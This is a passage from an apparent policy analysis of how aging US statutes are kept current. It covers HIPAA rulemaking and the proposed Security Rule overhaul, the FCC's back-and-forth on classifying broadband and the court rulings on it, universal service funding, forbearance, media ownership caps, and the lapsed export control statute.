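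HHS issued the Omnibus Rule 47 months after HITECH, taking 17 months to publish a proposal and another 30 to finish it. The HIPAA Journal reports a similar timeline for the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, which required HHS to align its rules on addiction-treatment records with HIPAA. HHS issued that final rule in February 2024, also after 47 months. Congress did not order the reproductive health rule, which HHS finished in less than half that time after *Dobbs*.

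Where Congress set a date, the comparison is more direct.

| What Congress ordered | Deadline | What HHS has done | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards (1996 act) | Feb. 1998 | Final rule, Feb. 2003 | 5 years |
| Standards for attaching documents to insurance claims (1996 act) | Feb. 1999 | Final rule, Mar. 2026 | 27 years |
| Privacy regulations (1996 act) | Feb. 2000 | Final rule, Dec. 2000 | 10 months |
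| Notice to patients after a data breach (HITECH) | Aug. 2009 | Interim rule, Aug. 2009 | About a week |
| A method for sharing penalties with victims (HITECH) | Feb. 2012 | Proposal projected for Nov. 2027 | Nearly 15 years so far |

The claims standard, which covers the test results and notes that an insurer may want to see before it pays, took the longest. GAO reports that when HHS adopted a format, the compliance date was May 2028, almost 32 years after the act. Such a standard depends on agreement among insurers, hospitals and software firms, and the 1996 act set its deadline before anyone had tried to develop one. This supports the suspicion that some deadlines are unrealistic from the start.

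HHS nearly met its deadline for breach notices because Congress had told it to issue an interim rule, which saved time by skipping public comments. The speed therefore came from the procedure as much as from the deadline. Troutman Pepper Locke suggests that delays may be more likely when HHS has no binding deadline. Judging by the table, statutory deadlines constrain HHS only loosely, and missing one had no visible consequence.

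HITECH did speed up rulemaking in one sense, because it gave HHS the power to write parts of the Omnibus Rule that it otherwise could not have written. A statutory order to write a rule also keeps a subject under consideration when presidents change. The penalty-sharing rule is still on HHS's agenda after four administrations, while the coordinated-care proposal, which no statute required, depended on the return of the president whose administration had proposed it.

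### What HHS could not update

HHS can change what HIPAA's rules require but has much less power to change who must follow them. The 1996 act applies the standards to health plans, clearinghouses (which convert claims from one format to another), and providers who send health information electronically in the standard transactions. A company that hospitals hired to handle their bills or store their files fell into none of these categories, even if it held millions of records.

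HHS worked around this in the first Privacy Rule by requiring hospitals and insurers to bind such contractors, known as business associates, by contract. If a billing company broke the contract, the hospital could sue it or drop it, but HHS could not penalize it. In 2009, HITECH made business associates liable to the same penalties as the organizations they work for (text reproduced on the blog HIPAAcast, 2014). Congress took 13 years to close the gap in the list, and HHS took nearly four more to write the rule.

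The 1996 act also set the penalty caps, so HHS could not raise them on its own. They were $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for repeated violations of one requirement, which a large insurer could treat as a minor expense. Congress raised the top annual cap to $1.5 million in HITECH.

HIPAA still does not cover health apps that people buy for themselves. If a woman records her blood pressure in an app she bought from its developer, HIPAA does not limit what the developer does with her readings, because the developer is not a health plan, clearinghouse or provider. If her hospital hires the developer to provide the same app to patients, the developer becomes a business associate and the full rules apply to the same data. Coverage therefore depends on who pays for the software. This was a reasonable way to identify medical records in 1996, but it is a poor one now that patients also keep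 them in apps they buy themselves.

Congress knew about the gap by 2009, when HITECH gave HHS a year to study privacy requirements for companies outside HIPAA, in consultation with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (US Code, copy on CustomsMobile). HITECH did not extend HIPAA to those companies, but it gave the FTC power to make vendors of personal health records report breaches. In 2024 the FTC amended its rule to clarify that it covers health apps. This partly closed the gap, but the rule requires companies to disclose breaches and sets no general limits on selling the data. States can go further because HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in force.

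The 2026 Privacy Rule codifies the gap in HIPAA's coverage. It defines a "personal health application" as an app that serves the consumer and that no covered organization or business associate manages. When a patient asks, a hospital must send her records to such an app free of charge, and HIPAA stops protecting them when they arrive. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Paula Stannard, who directs HHS's civil rights office, is "convinced" the rule will improve data sharing and coordination of care. It probably will. Patients have good reasons to want their own records, and hospitals have used privacy as an excuse to withhold them. But HHS has updated the rules only for the organizations it controls, and the update increases the amount of data held by apps it doesn't control.

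### The Security Rule aged without amendment

The 1996 act required HHS to write security standards that take account of cost, the technical capabilities of record systems, and the needs of small and rural providers. It also required organizations to maintain "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards against threats they could reasonably anticipate. HHS built this flexibility into the 2003 Security Rule by dividing its detailed instructions into "required" and "addressable" ones. Organizations had to carry out every required instruction. For an addressable one, they had to decide whether it was reasonable in their circumstances and, if it wasn't, write down why and use an equivalent measure where that was reasonable.

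Encryption, which scrambles data so that a thief cannot read it, is addressable. In 2003 it slowed computers down and was awkward to manage, so a two-doctor practice might reasonably have decided against it. Ordinary laptops and phones now include it, and the same decision would be hard to defend. The rule's text did not have to change to produce this result, which is what advocates of technology-neutral drafting hope for. This helps explain why HHS has amended the Security Rule only once, in 2013, without the rule becoming as plainly obsolete as ECPA's 180-day rule.

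A flexible standard keeps up with technology only if someone can enforce its current meaning, which HHS failed to do against the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. HHS fined the hospital $4.3 million after the theft of an unencrypted laptop and the loss of two unencrypted thumb drives. In January 2021 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, threw out the penalty. It held that the rule required a mechanism to encrypt data but not one that protected every device, and the hospital had an encryption policy and tools for carrying it out.

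In the same month, Congress tried to encourage better security with Public Law 116-321, a standalone law that amended HITECH. When HHS sets fines, audits or other remedies, it must now consider whether an organization has had "recognized security practices" in place for the previous 12 months. The term includes standards and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that publishes a widely used cybersecurity framework. In April 2022, HHS asked the public how organizations were putting such practices in place.

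This is one of the cleverest ways of keeping law current in the HIPAA record. NIST issued a new edition of its framework in 2024, and what counts as a recognized practice could change with it without action by Congress or HHS. HHS could not easily do the same in its regulations, because federal publication rules limit an agency to the specific edition of a document it cites. But the law rewards good practice only when HHS is already investigating, and an organization that ignores the framework is no worse off than before.

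On January 6, 2025, HHS proposed replacing the HIPAA Security Rule's flexibility with fixed duties. *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (Bourque, 2026) traces the proposal to the rise in breaches affecting at least 500 people between 2018 and 2023. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that the proposal would abolish the addressable category and expand the requirements for encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Organizations would have to scan for vulnerabilities every six months. Every year, they would have to test their defenses with simulated attacks, audit their compliance, and get written verification from each business associate that its safeguards were in place.

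The best argument for the proposal is the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a clearinghouse owned by UnitedHealth. Troutman Pepper Locke calls it the largest health care data breach in US history. UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate that the attackers entered through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. The existing rule requires organizations to verify who is logging in but lets them choose the method. Change Healthcare had the resources to choose a better one, so the lack of money that small providers face doesn't explain the failure. The attack also stopped payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country that had no say in how the company secured its portal. An organization that weighs only its own costs will tend to spend too little on security when others bear much of the damage.

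In December 2025, the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives (CHIME), whose members run hospitals' computer systems, and more than 100 health systems and other provider groups asked HHS to withdraw its proposed overhaul of the HIPAA security rule. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that they objected to the cost and to deadlines they considered unreasonable, and that HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal. They also argued that it contradicted the administration's policy of deregulation. HHS itself estimated the cost at about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four.

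HHS can easily answer their complaint about deadlines, because the statute sets 180 days as a minimum and lets HHS allow longer. Their complaint about cost has more legal weight than ordinary lobbying, because the 1996 act requires HHS to consider the needs of small and rural providers when it sets security standards. A court that no longer defers to the agency might ask how a uniform list of duties meets that requirement.

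HHS should make the proposal's multi-factor authentication and encryption measures mandatory. They are cheap relative to the harm they prevent, and few organizations could still give an honest reason for refusing them, so leaving them optional mostly protects those that are behind. Annual audits, network maps and yearly letters from every contractor take far more staff time for a less visible benefit, and they burden small practices most. HHS could keep the flexible standard for much of the rest of the proposal. Davis Wright Tremaine expects a similar outcome, with HHS finalizing the less controversial proposals that reduce risk most.

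Fixed duties would also age faster than the flexible ones they would replace. A rule that requires multi-factor authentication works well until attackers routinely defeat it, and HHS has amended the Security Rule once in 23 years. In September 2025 the government's regulatory agenda scheduled final action on the overhaul for May 2026, but the current edition lists it as a long-term action dated July 2027. Because the statute sets a minimum compliance period, hospitals would then have until at least early 2028 to install controls that might have stopped the Change Healthcare attack in 2024.

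## Agency reversals and court rulings: the Telecommunications Act of 1996

HHS could not extend HIPAA to app developers, because Congress had listed the organizations the law covers. The FCC got around a similar limit for two decades. Between 2002 and 2024 it moved internet providers into its most heavily regulated category, then out, then back in, although the statute's wording did not change. A court ended the practice in January 2025.

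### Categories from before broadband

The Communications Act of 1934 regulates different services under separate titles and imposes the heaviest duties on telephone service. Phone companies are "common carriers" under Title II, so they must charge reasonable rates, treat customers alike, connect with other networks and pay into a fund that subsidizes service.

In 1996 Congress also distinguished two kinds of service. A telecommunications service offers the public, for a fee, transmission between points the user chooses, "without change in the form or content of the information". An information service offers a capability for storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications". Only a company that provides a telecommunications service is a common carrier. Congress took the distinction from a 1980 FCC decision that separated ordinary phone service from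 computer services over phone lines, as the Sixth Circuit recounts in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025).

The distinction suited the internet of 1996. A household bought transmission from the local phone company and used it to dial up a second company, which sold internet access. In 1998 the FCC classified that access as an information service. The same year it classified DSL, a faster way of moving data over the same phone lines, as a telecommunications service, and nobody in the industry objected.

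Cable companies then began selling transmission and internet access together over their own wires for one monthly price. Their product moved the user's data unchanged, as a phone line does, and also let the user retrieve stored information. It was not a cable service, because the statute defines that as essentially one-way video.

### Broadband's changing category

In 2002 the FCC ruled that internet access over cable was a single, integrated information service. Rivals wanted the agency to find that cable companies were also offering transmission, which would have made them common carriers. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in 2005 as *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services*, and it depended on the meaning of "offering". Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the FCC's reading to a pizzeria's claim that it does not offer delivery but will bake you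 a pizza and bring it to your house.

In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court majority found the word "offer" in the Act ambiguous, so under *Chevron* it accepted the FCC's classification of cable broadband as an information service without deciding whether that was the best reading. The Court added that the agency could change its mind if it gave adequate reasons, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains. By 2007 the FCC had also classified broadband over phone lines, power lines and wireless networks as information services.

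The label mattered because of net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block, slow or favor particular websites and services. The FCC adopted it as voluntary guidelines in 2005, according to Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*, and tried to enforce them against Comcast in 2008. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out that attempt in 2010. The FCC then wrote formal rules but kept broadband classified as an information service. In 2014 the same court held that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers, so the FCC had to either drop net neutrality or reclassify broadband.

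| Year | FCC decision | Category | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Classified cable internet | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2010 | Wrote net neutrality rules without reclassifying | Information service | D.C. Circuit rejected the approach in 2014 |
| 2015 | Reclassified broadband and restored the rules | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
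| 2017 | Reversed the 2015 decision | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld the new category in 2019 |
| 2024 | Reversed the 2017 decision | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down in 2025 |

The D.C. Circuit upheld opposite readings of the same sentences three years apart. Under *Chevron*, both rulings were correct.

In June 2024, two months after the last reversal, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Sixth Circuit, which no longer had to defer to the FCC, blocked the 2024 order that August, before it had taken effect, and struck it down on January 2, 2025. The court reasoned that the statute defines an information service as the offering of a "capability" for handling information, so a provider need not handle any information itself. Broadband qualified because it lets customers retrieve information such as films from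 Netflix's servers.

The FCC reasonably objected that this reasoning would make phone service, the standard telecommunications service, an information service too, because a telephone also lets people get information from others. The court replied that "information" in the definition means something recorded, such as data on a computer, whereas a phone company transmits speech that the speaker creates during the call. That distinction works for a conversation but is harder to apply to voicemail and call menus, which the FCC had raised, because the caller there retrieves a stored recording.

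The court's argument from the rest of the 1996 Act was stronger. Section 230 of the Act declares a policy of leaving the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", and its definitions mention an information service "that provides access to the Internet". Given this language, Congress probably did not think it was making internet providers common carriers.

If the court is right, Congress chose light regulation for internet access, the FCC twice departed from that choice, and the definitions were never out of date. If the FCC was right in 2024, a definition from the dial-up era now exempts the country's main communications network from the duties of a phone company. Whether the statute has ossified depends on its purpose, which is disputed.

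### Whether reversal is a way of keeping current

The FCC's changes in position would count as updating if they followed changes in the network. The 2002 ruling did, since it fitted a new kind of service into the statute within a few years of its arrival. The FCC could make a similar case for its 2015 and 2024 decisions based on how people use the technology, since it argued that customers had come to see their provider mainly as a conduit to other companies' services.

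The FCC reversed its 2015 order in 2017, less than three years later. The internet had changed far less in that time than the commission's membership had. Commissioners had split along party lines in 2015, under Barack Obama, and the next two reversals came after Donald Trump and then Joe Biden took office. Because the FCC drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same facts, changes in the facts cannot explain the reversals.

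The reversals also did not last. The 2015 order was in force for about three years, and the 2024 order never took effect. Chief Judge Sutton of the Sixth Circuit calculated that broadband had been an information service for all but three of the 28 years since the Act. A rule that may not survive the next election is a poor guide for a provider deciding what to build or a website worried about blocking. Only the 2002 ruling could be said to have fixed the outdated part of the Act, and only by people who agree with it.

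The reversals kept a democratic check on a choice that Congress would not make, because voters who cared about net neutrality could affect it by electing a president. This benefit is one of accountability, and it would have been just as strong if the technology had not changed.

The Sixth Circuit's 2025 ruling has replaced this instability with something closer to ossification of the statute. The court used 1990s dictionaries to determine the ordinary meaning of the Act's words when Congress adopted them. Under that method, later changes in how people use the internet cannot move broadband to another category. In a memo for the March 2026 hearing on the Act, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff described the ruling as "likely ending the regulatory back-and-forth".

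State law continues to change. California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality laws, and the Congressional Research Service expects that the FCC could not override them, because federal courts have held that an agency cannot preempt state rules in a field it has no power to regulate. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, laments in *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) that the ruling also eliminated rules that would probably have stopped providers from selling location data without consent. Congress shares responsibility for that gap because it canceled the FCC's earlier privacy rules for internet providers by fast-track resolution in 2017.

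### What a vague statute can still do

Until *Loper Bright*, courts treated ambiguity in a statute as an implicit delegation of authority to the agency. The ruling ended that practice, but specific agency decisions that courts had already upheld under *Chevron* remain in force. When Congress expressly gives an agency discretion, courts still respect the grant and check only that the agency stays within it.

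The Sixth Circuit read *Loper Bright*'s protection for old decisions narrowly. It held that *Brand X*, which had upheld the FCC's 2002 ruling, did not bind it in reviewing a different order on the same statutory words. The Congressional Research Service concludes that an agency can no longer rely on a legal theory merely because judges once accepted it. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* adds that appeals courts are now more likely to disagree with one another. A vague phrase could then have different meanings in Ohio and California until the Supreme Court settles the question.

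An old statute's general standard of conduct can cover new problems even where its definition of a service does not. In August 2025 the same appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, upheld an FCC rule that requires phone companies to report breaches of customers' personal data (*Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*). In 1934 Congress did not mention data breaches but required carriers' practices to be "just and reasonable", and the judges decided for themselves that this standard covers how a carrier handles a breach.

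Universal service is the clearest case of open delegation in the 1996 Act. The term means affordable service everywhere, including rural areas where it costs more to provide. Congress defined it as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" and told the FCC to set that level periodically, considering advances in technology. It also gave the FCC criteria, including whether a service is essential to education, public health or public safety and whether most households already subscribe to it.

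Opponents of the resulting fund argued that this was too much power to give away. The statute sets no rate or ceiling for the fees that carriers pay, and the FCC relies on a private company to project how much money the fund needs. An appeals court agreed in 2024, but the Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress had limited the FCC adequately by requiring it to raise an amount "sufficient" for the program, which rules out raising too much as well as too little.

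*Loper Bright* and *Consumers' Research*, decided a year apart, can be reconciled by looking at what Congress wrote. In the broadband definitions, Congress described two services and gave no one the power to revise those descriptions, whereas in the universal service section it told the FCC to revisit what the term covers and listed what to consider. Congress can therefore still have an agency keep a term current if it writes that instruction into the statute.

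The universal service section also has a mechanism for staying current, but it does not cover the fund's outdated source of revenue. The fund now subsidizes broadband as well as phone service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural clinics. Its money comes from a charge on carriers' interstate and international voice revenues. As people make fewer paid calls, the FCC has to charge a higher rate on what remains. The rate rose from under 6% in 2000 to a record 38.1% in the last quarter of 2025, and was 37.6% in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, a carrier with $20 of such revenue from a customer owes about $7.50.

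Reclassifying broadband as a telecommunications service would have given the FCC a firmer basis for charging internet providers too, but the Sixth Circuit ruled against reclassification. Even the FCC's spending on broadband rests on an indirect argument, because the Act refers to an evolving level of *telecommunications* services. The FCC pays companies to provide phone service and requires them to offer broadband as a condition of the money. An appeals court accepted this in 2014, relying partly on *Chevron*.

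### Forbearance

Congress created forbearance after the Supreme Court held in 1994 that the FCC could not excuse phone companies from a statutory duty to file their prices, according to Gomez's dissent from a later FCC decision (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2026). Forbearance requires the FCC to stop applying a provision to a telecommunications carrier if the provision is no longer needed either to keep rates reasonable or to protect consumers, and dropping it serves the public interest.

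If a carrier petitions for this relief and the FCC does not deny the petition within a year, or 15 months with an extension, the law treats the petition as granted. Deadlock at the FCC can therefore remove a regulation, whereas HIPAA's default led to a new regulation when Congress deadlocked.

Verizon received the most striking grant. It asked in December 2004 for relief from Title II for its broadband services, and the extended deadline passed on March 19, 2006 with the commissioners tied (Light Reading, *Verizon Gets FCC Relief*, 2006). The request was therefore granted by default, without an FCC order or official reasons. Competitors sued and lost. The judges explained that the commission "did not grant Verizon's petition and it did not deny it" (eWeek, *Court Backs FCC in Verizon Broadband Ruling*). Two House Democrats, John Dingell and Ed Markey, introduced a bill in 2007 to delete the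 default provision, but it is still in the statute.

In 2005 the FCC found that competition from cable had weakened Qwest's hold on Omaha, Nebraska, and used its forbearance power to release the company from duties to sell parts of its network to rivals. Channel Futures' *Forbearance Frenzy* (2007) reports that other phone companies then flooded the agency with petitions. In 2009 the FCC required petitions to be complete when filed and put the burden of proof on the petitioner. A decade later it used forbearance to lift requirements imposed when local phone companies began entering long distance more than 20 years earlier.

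Forbearance has worked as Congress intended, though it has made regulation somewhat less transparent. It also helped the FCC apply an old statute selectively. When the agency classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2024, it forbore from most of Title II, including the power to set rates, because it did not want to regulate internet providers exactly like the telephone monopoly of 1934.

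Forbearance only allows the FCC to remove requirements, so the agency could never have used it to extend the universal service charge to a new group of companies. It also applies only to telecommunications carriers, which leaves out broadcasters and cable television.

### Reviews on a schedule

The 1996 Act also requires the FCC to review its telecommunications rules in every even-numbered year and to repeal or modify any that competition has made unnecessary. Fourteen reviews were due between 1998 and 2024, but they do not seem to have been thorough. Radio Online's *FCC Removes Nearly 3000 Words of Rules in DDD Initiative* reports that the rules awaiting deletion in 2025 included some on connections between phone networks that a court had struck down more than 25 years earlier.

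The FCC removed rules in a campaign named "Delete, Delete, Delete", which its chairman, Brendan Carr, began in March 2025. By the seventh round a year later, according to the FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2026), it had cut about 1,274 provisions, 149,566 words and more than 338 pages. The provisions it lists for the seven rounds add up to only 642, so the larger figure must include other orders or reflect a different way of counting. A December 2025 FCC release mentions rules for rabbit-ear television receivers. The last round removed rules on installment payments for radio licenses, which the FCC had stopped offering in 1997, and on a television spectrum auction that ended in 2017.

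To save time, the FCC skipped the usual proposal stage and published each batch of deletions as a final rule. It took comments for a short period (20 days in the seventh round) and promised to withdraw any deletion that drew a serious objection. PRIA's *Delete, Delete, Delete; Withdrawal* (2026) records that the FCC withdrew some deletions in January 2026. Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, agreed that several rules in the final batch were obsolete, but argued that the FCC should not delete rules adopted after public comment without public comment.

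Her objection matters little for dead rules but would matter a great deal if the FCC used the shortcut on a rule that still binds someone. Most of the deletions seem harmless because they removed text that no longer had any effect, and for the same reason they did little to update the law. The FCC's biennial reviews fit the pattern in *Dynamic Rulemaking*, which found that formal reviews prompted hardly any revisions. The FCC finally cleared its rulebook under a chairman who wanted to do so.

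The 1996 Act also required a separate review, every two years, of the FCC's limits on how many stations one company may own. Congress changed the interval to four years in 2004. The FCC finished the 2018 review in December 2023, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Vacates Portions of Local Television Ownership Rule*, and a court struck down part of the result in 2025. The FCC published proposals for the 2022 review in September 2025.

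Litigation has undone some outcomes. In 2017 the FCC ended its ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area. Radio Online's *FCC Order Reinstates 2016 Quadrennial Media Ownership Rules* reports that an appeals court vacated the decision and the agency had to reinstate the ban. The Supreme Court restored the repeal in 2021. By then the newspaper business that the ban was meant to keep in check had been shrinking for years.

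The limit on national television ownership has the longest history. It began in 1941 at a few stations and rose to twelve in 1984, when the FCC also capped a company's reach at 25% of the national audience. Congress raised that cap to 35% in 1996. The FCC raised it to 45% in June 2003, and Congress cut it to 39% within eight months. This was Congress's fastest repair in the record of the 1996 Act, and its purpose was to stop the FCC from loosening a rule.

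On August 6, 2026, the FCC voted two to one to repeal the cap, effective January 11, 2027. There is a strong case that the cap was outdated. Streaming took 47.5% of American television viewing in December 2025, more than either broadcast or cable, and streaming companies face no such limit. It is much less clear whether the FCC had the power to repeal the cap.

The FCC argues in the Federal Register (2026) that Congress told it in 2004 to "modify its rules", and that the power to modify a rule includes the power to modify it again. Gomez answers that Congress also took the 39% limit out of the four-yearly review, barred the FCC from forbearing from it, and gave companies that exceed it two years to sell stations. She believes forbearance applies only to statutes, so the bar on it would prove that Congress saw the cap as statutory. But forbearance also applies to regulations, according to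 the FCC's own guide to the procedure. The duty to sell is better evidence, because it would be odd to require companies to come back under a limit that the agency could abolish at will.

Several Republicans share her view, including Tom DeLay, who negotiated the 39% compromise as House majority leader. A court that reviews the repeal will owe the FCC no deference. The agency had already waived the cap in March 2026 to let Nexstar buy Tegna, and the combined company would reach 54.5% of the audience by the FCC's count. The Washington Examiner's *FCC removes TV broadcasters' market share cap* (2026) reported in August that the $6.2 billion purchase was stuck in court.

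The FCC now wants to treat its local limits similarly. It scheduled a December 2026 vote on an order that would turn them into starting points for case-by-case review (Manfredi, 2026, *FCC Sets December Vote to Update Ownership Rules*). *FCC to Vote on Lifting Radio's Hard Local Ownership Caps* (Coats, 2026) reports that the order would also end the separate limits on AM and FM stations. Case-by-case review cannot go out of date as a numerical limit can, but it replaces a published rule with the judgment of whoever runs the FCC when a deal is proposed.

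### What Congress itself changed

Congress has made few changes to the core of the 1996 Act, apart from renewing laws with expiry dates, such as those authorizing spectrum auctions and governing satellite television.

| Provision | Changes by Congress since 1996 | Other changes in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the two services | New paragraph numbers in 2010, same words | FCC reversals; Sixth Circuit ruling |
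| Forbearance | None | FCC procedures in 2009 |
| Two-yearly review of rules | None | Mass deletions from 2025 |
| Media ownership | 39% cap and four-yearly review, 2004 | Repeated FCC orders and lawsuits |
| Universal service | Additions such as internet filters in subsidized schools, 2000 | FCC added broadband |
| Section 230 | Parental-control notices, 1998; sex-trafficking exception, 2018 | Broad reading by courts |

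In May 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's defamatory post because the company moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing would have been safer. Less than nine months later, Congress responded with Section 230, which protected online services from liability both for what their users post and for their decisions to remove it.

Congress wrote Section 230 to cover any "interactive computer service", and courts have applied it to products that did not exist in 1996, including Facebook's recommendations and the design of the dating app Grindr. The majority staff's memo suggests that courts have arguably gone further than Congress intended. The technology-neutral wording has led to few amendments but a great deal of litigation.

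The 2018 amendment to Section 230 let states prosecute websites that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. Later proposals would have limited protection for content that exploits children, required platforms to explain their moderation, or repealed the section. By March 2026, neither chamber had taken up any of the proposals listed in the memo. Republicans who object to the removal of posts and Democrats who object to what stays up both want to amend the section, but in opposite directions.

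Net neutrality is a clearer example of the same obstacle. In the 2019–2020 Congress, several bills would have written basic net neutrality duties into the statute while denying the FCC power to treat providers as common carriers. Others would have granted that power, and a 2022 bill would have added broadband by name to the definition of a telecommunications service. Supporters of both kinds of bill accepted some federal rule but disagreed over how much authority should come with it. While *Chevron* lasted, each party could hope to get everything it wanted from the FCC after the next election, which gave Congress a reason not to compromise.

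### The 2026 hearing

Participants in the March 2026 House hearing agreed much more about the Act's age than about what should replace it. The majority staff asked whether Congress should drop separate titles for separate technologies and treat similar services alike. O'Rielly (2026), in *Testimony of the Honorable Michael O'Rielly*, wanted any rewrite to focus on the 1934 act, which the 1996 act amended, and to relieve the older industries of their burdens.

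Pickering (2026), in *Opening Statement by Chip Pickering*, celebrated the Act. He had worked on it as a Senate aide and now leads INCOMPAS, a trade group for companies that build competing networks and so depend on the Act's market-opening rules. Pallone (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, was more concerned with the people applying the law than with its age. In *Pallone on Anniversary of Telecommunications Act*, he accused the Trump administration and Carr of undermining the Act's goals.

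The majority's memo contained questions but no draft bill, and Congress has not rewritten the Act since. Universal service seems the part most likely to change. Hudson and Matsui, the subcommittee's leaders, belong to a working group from both parties and both chambers that is discussing legislation on the fund. The fund's fee is rising, and the FCC is now unlikely to solve that problem by reinterpreting the Act.

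## Expired statute, current regulations: export controls

Congress kept the Telecommunications Act in force and changed little of it, but it let the main export control statute expire in 1994. The statute stayed expired for about 23 of the next 24 years, while the Commerce Department kept the regulations in force and continued to revise them, in some years more than twenty times.

### A statute that kept running out

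The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to most American exports, but their detailed rules concern "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The regulations list these items in the Commerce Control List. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) reports that only 0.4% of US exports by value required a license in 2019.

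After the Second World War, Congress gave the president the power to control exports for a few years at a time. The Export Control Act of 1949 was due to expire in 1951, but Congress renewed it for almost twenty years with few amendments. Congress passed replacements in 1969 and 1979, and today's regulations descend from the 1979 law, the Export Administration Act.

Congress began missing the renewal dates in the 1970s. When the 1969 act lapsed in 1976, Gerald Ford kept the controls in place under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Later presidents did so under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate most foreign transactions. They relied on it during short lapses in the 1980s and in 1990, and then during a long one.

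*Legal Authority* (2001), a supplement to the published regulations, gives the dates. The 1979 act expired on August 20, 1994, the day after Bill Clinton signed an emergency order. Congress revived the act on November 13, 2000, but only until August 20, 2001. George W. Bush signed the next emergency order three days before that date, so the regulations had legal authority throughout.

A declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so the export emergency needed a new presidential notice every August. Presidents issued sixteen in a row after 2001. In 2017 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule solely to cite the latest notice, according to its *Federal Register Notices 2017* (2017).

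Congress ended the arrangement on August 13, 2018, with the Export Control Reform Act, part of the annual defense bill. The act has no expiry date, and it kept the existing regulations in force until the Commerce Department changed them.

### Whether the regulations went stale

If regulations need a statute in force to stay current, the export control regulations should have stopped changing when theirs expired in 1994 and again in 2001. The table counts Federal Register entries in four of the running lists published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002): *Rules Affecting the EAR* for 1996, a list for 2000 and early 2001, *Federal Register Notices Affecting the EAR* for 2001 to 2005, and the 2017 list. The counts exclude orders against individual companies and people but include proposals and notices, which are a minority of the entries.

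| Period | The statute | Entries | Entries per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Mar.–Dec. 1996 | Expired | 10 | 1.1 |
| Jan.–mid-Nov. 2000 | Expired | 20 | 1.9 |
| Mid-Nov. 2000–Aug. 2001 | In force | 9 | 1.0 |
| 2002 | Expired | 25 | 2.1 |
| 2003 | Expired | 18 | 1.5 |
| 2004 | Expired | 45 | 3.8 |
| 2005 | Expired | 30 | 2.5 |
| 2017 | Expired | At least 24 | 2.0 |

The regulations changed least during the nine months when the statute was in force. That period is too short to show that the statute slowed change, especially since a new president took office partway through. But the regulations clearly kept changing without it.

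Many of the 23 rules on the 2017 list were not updates. Nine added, removed or edited names on lists of foreign parties, and several others corrected errors. Most of the technical changes came from two rules, one that revised 50 entries on the control list and another that revised 13 entries on missile technology.

The larger changes are better evidence. In March 1996, nineteen months into the first long lapse, an interim rule reorganized all the regulations and put them in plainer language. The bureau had begun the project before the act expired, setting up a task group in November 1993 and asking for comments in February 1994. It continued the work during the lapse and published a proposal in May 1995.

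The encryption rules changed even more. In December 1996 the bureau took over encryption products from the State Department's munitions list and let companies export a fairly weak standard if they promised to add a way to recover the keys. By January 2000 it allowed exports of any encryption product to private buyers in every country except a few that the government accused of supporting terrorism. The 1979 act had expired before the bureau issued either rule.

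The regulations sometimes changed before the statute did. In 1997 the bureau first published the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license. The list began with organizations suspected of diverting goods to weapons programs, grew to cover other threats to national security, and reached 1,644 names by 2020. Congress did not explicitly authorize it by statute until 2018.

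The lapse was still an imperfect experiment, because a detailed statute with its own conditions disappeared but IEEPA gave the president all the authority the regulations needed. The record shows that regulations can stay current under a broad emergency power, but not what would happen if Congress delegated no authority at all.

### What the lapse damaged

The statute's expiry affected penalties most. Regulations in force under IEEPA carried IEEPA's penalties, which the bureau could not raise on its own. Congress briefly revived the 1979 act in 2000, in a law whose title began "To provide for increased penalties", but the act and its higher penalties lapsed nine months later. Congress raised IEEPA's penalties in October 2007, and *Export Controls 2007 in Review* (Epstein 2008) ranked the increase among the year's biggest changes for exporters. The 2018 act raised the maximum civil penalty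 again, from $250,000 to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

Enforcement continued. The lists for 2002 to 2004 include 20 orders against particular companies and people, and Epstein noted a growing number of criminal prosecutions. But the 2018 act gave the bureau stronger powers, including authority to run undercover operations and set up front companies for them.

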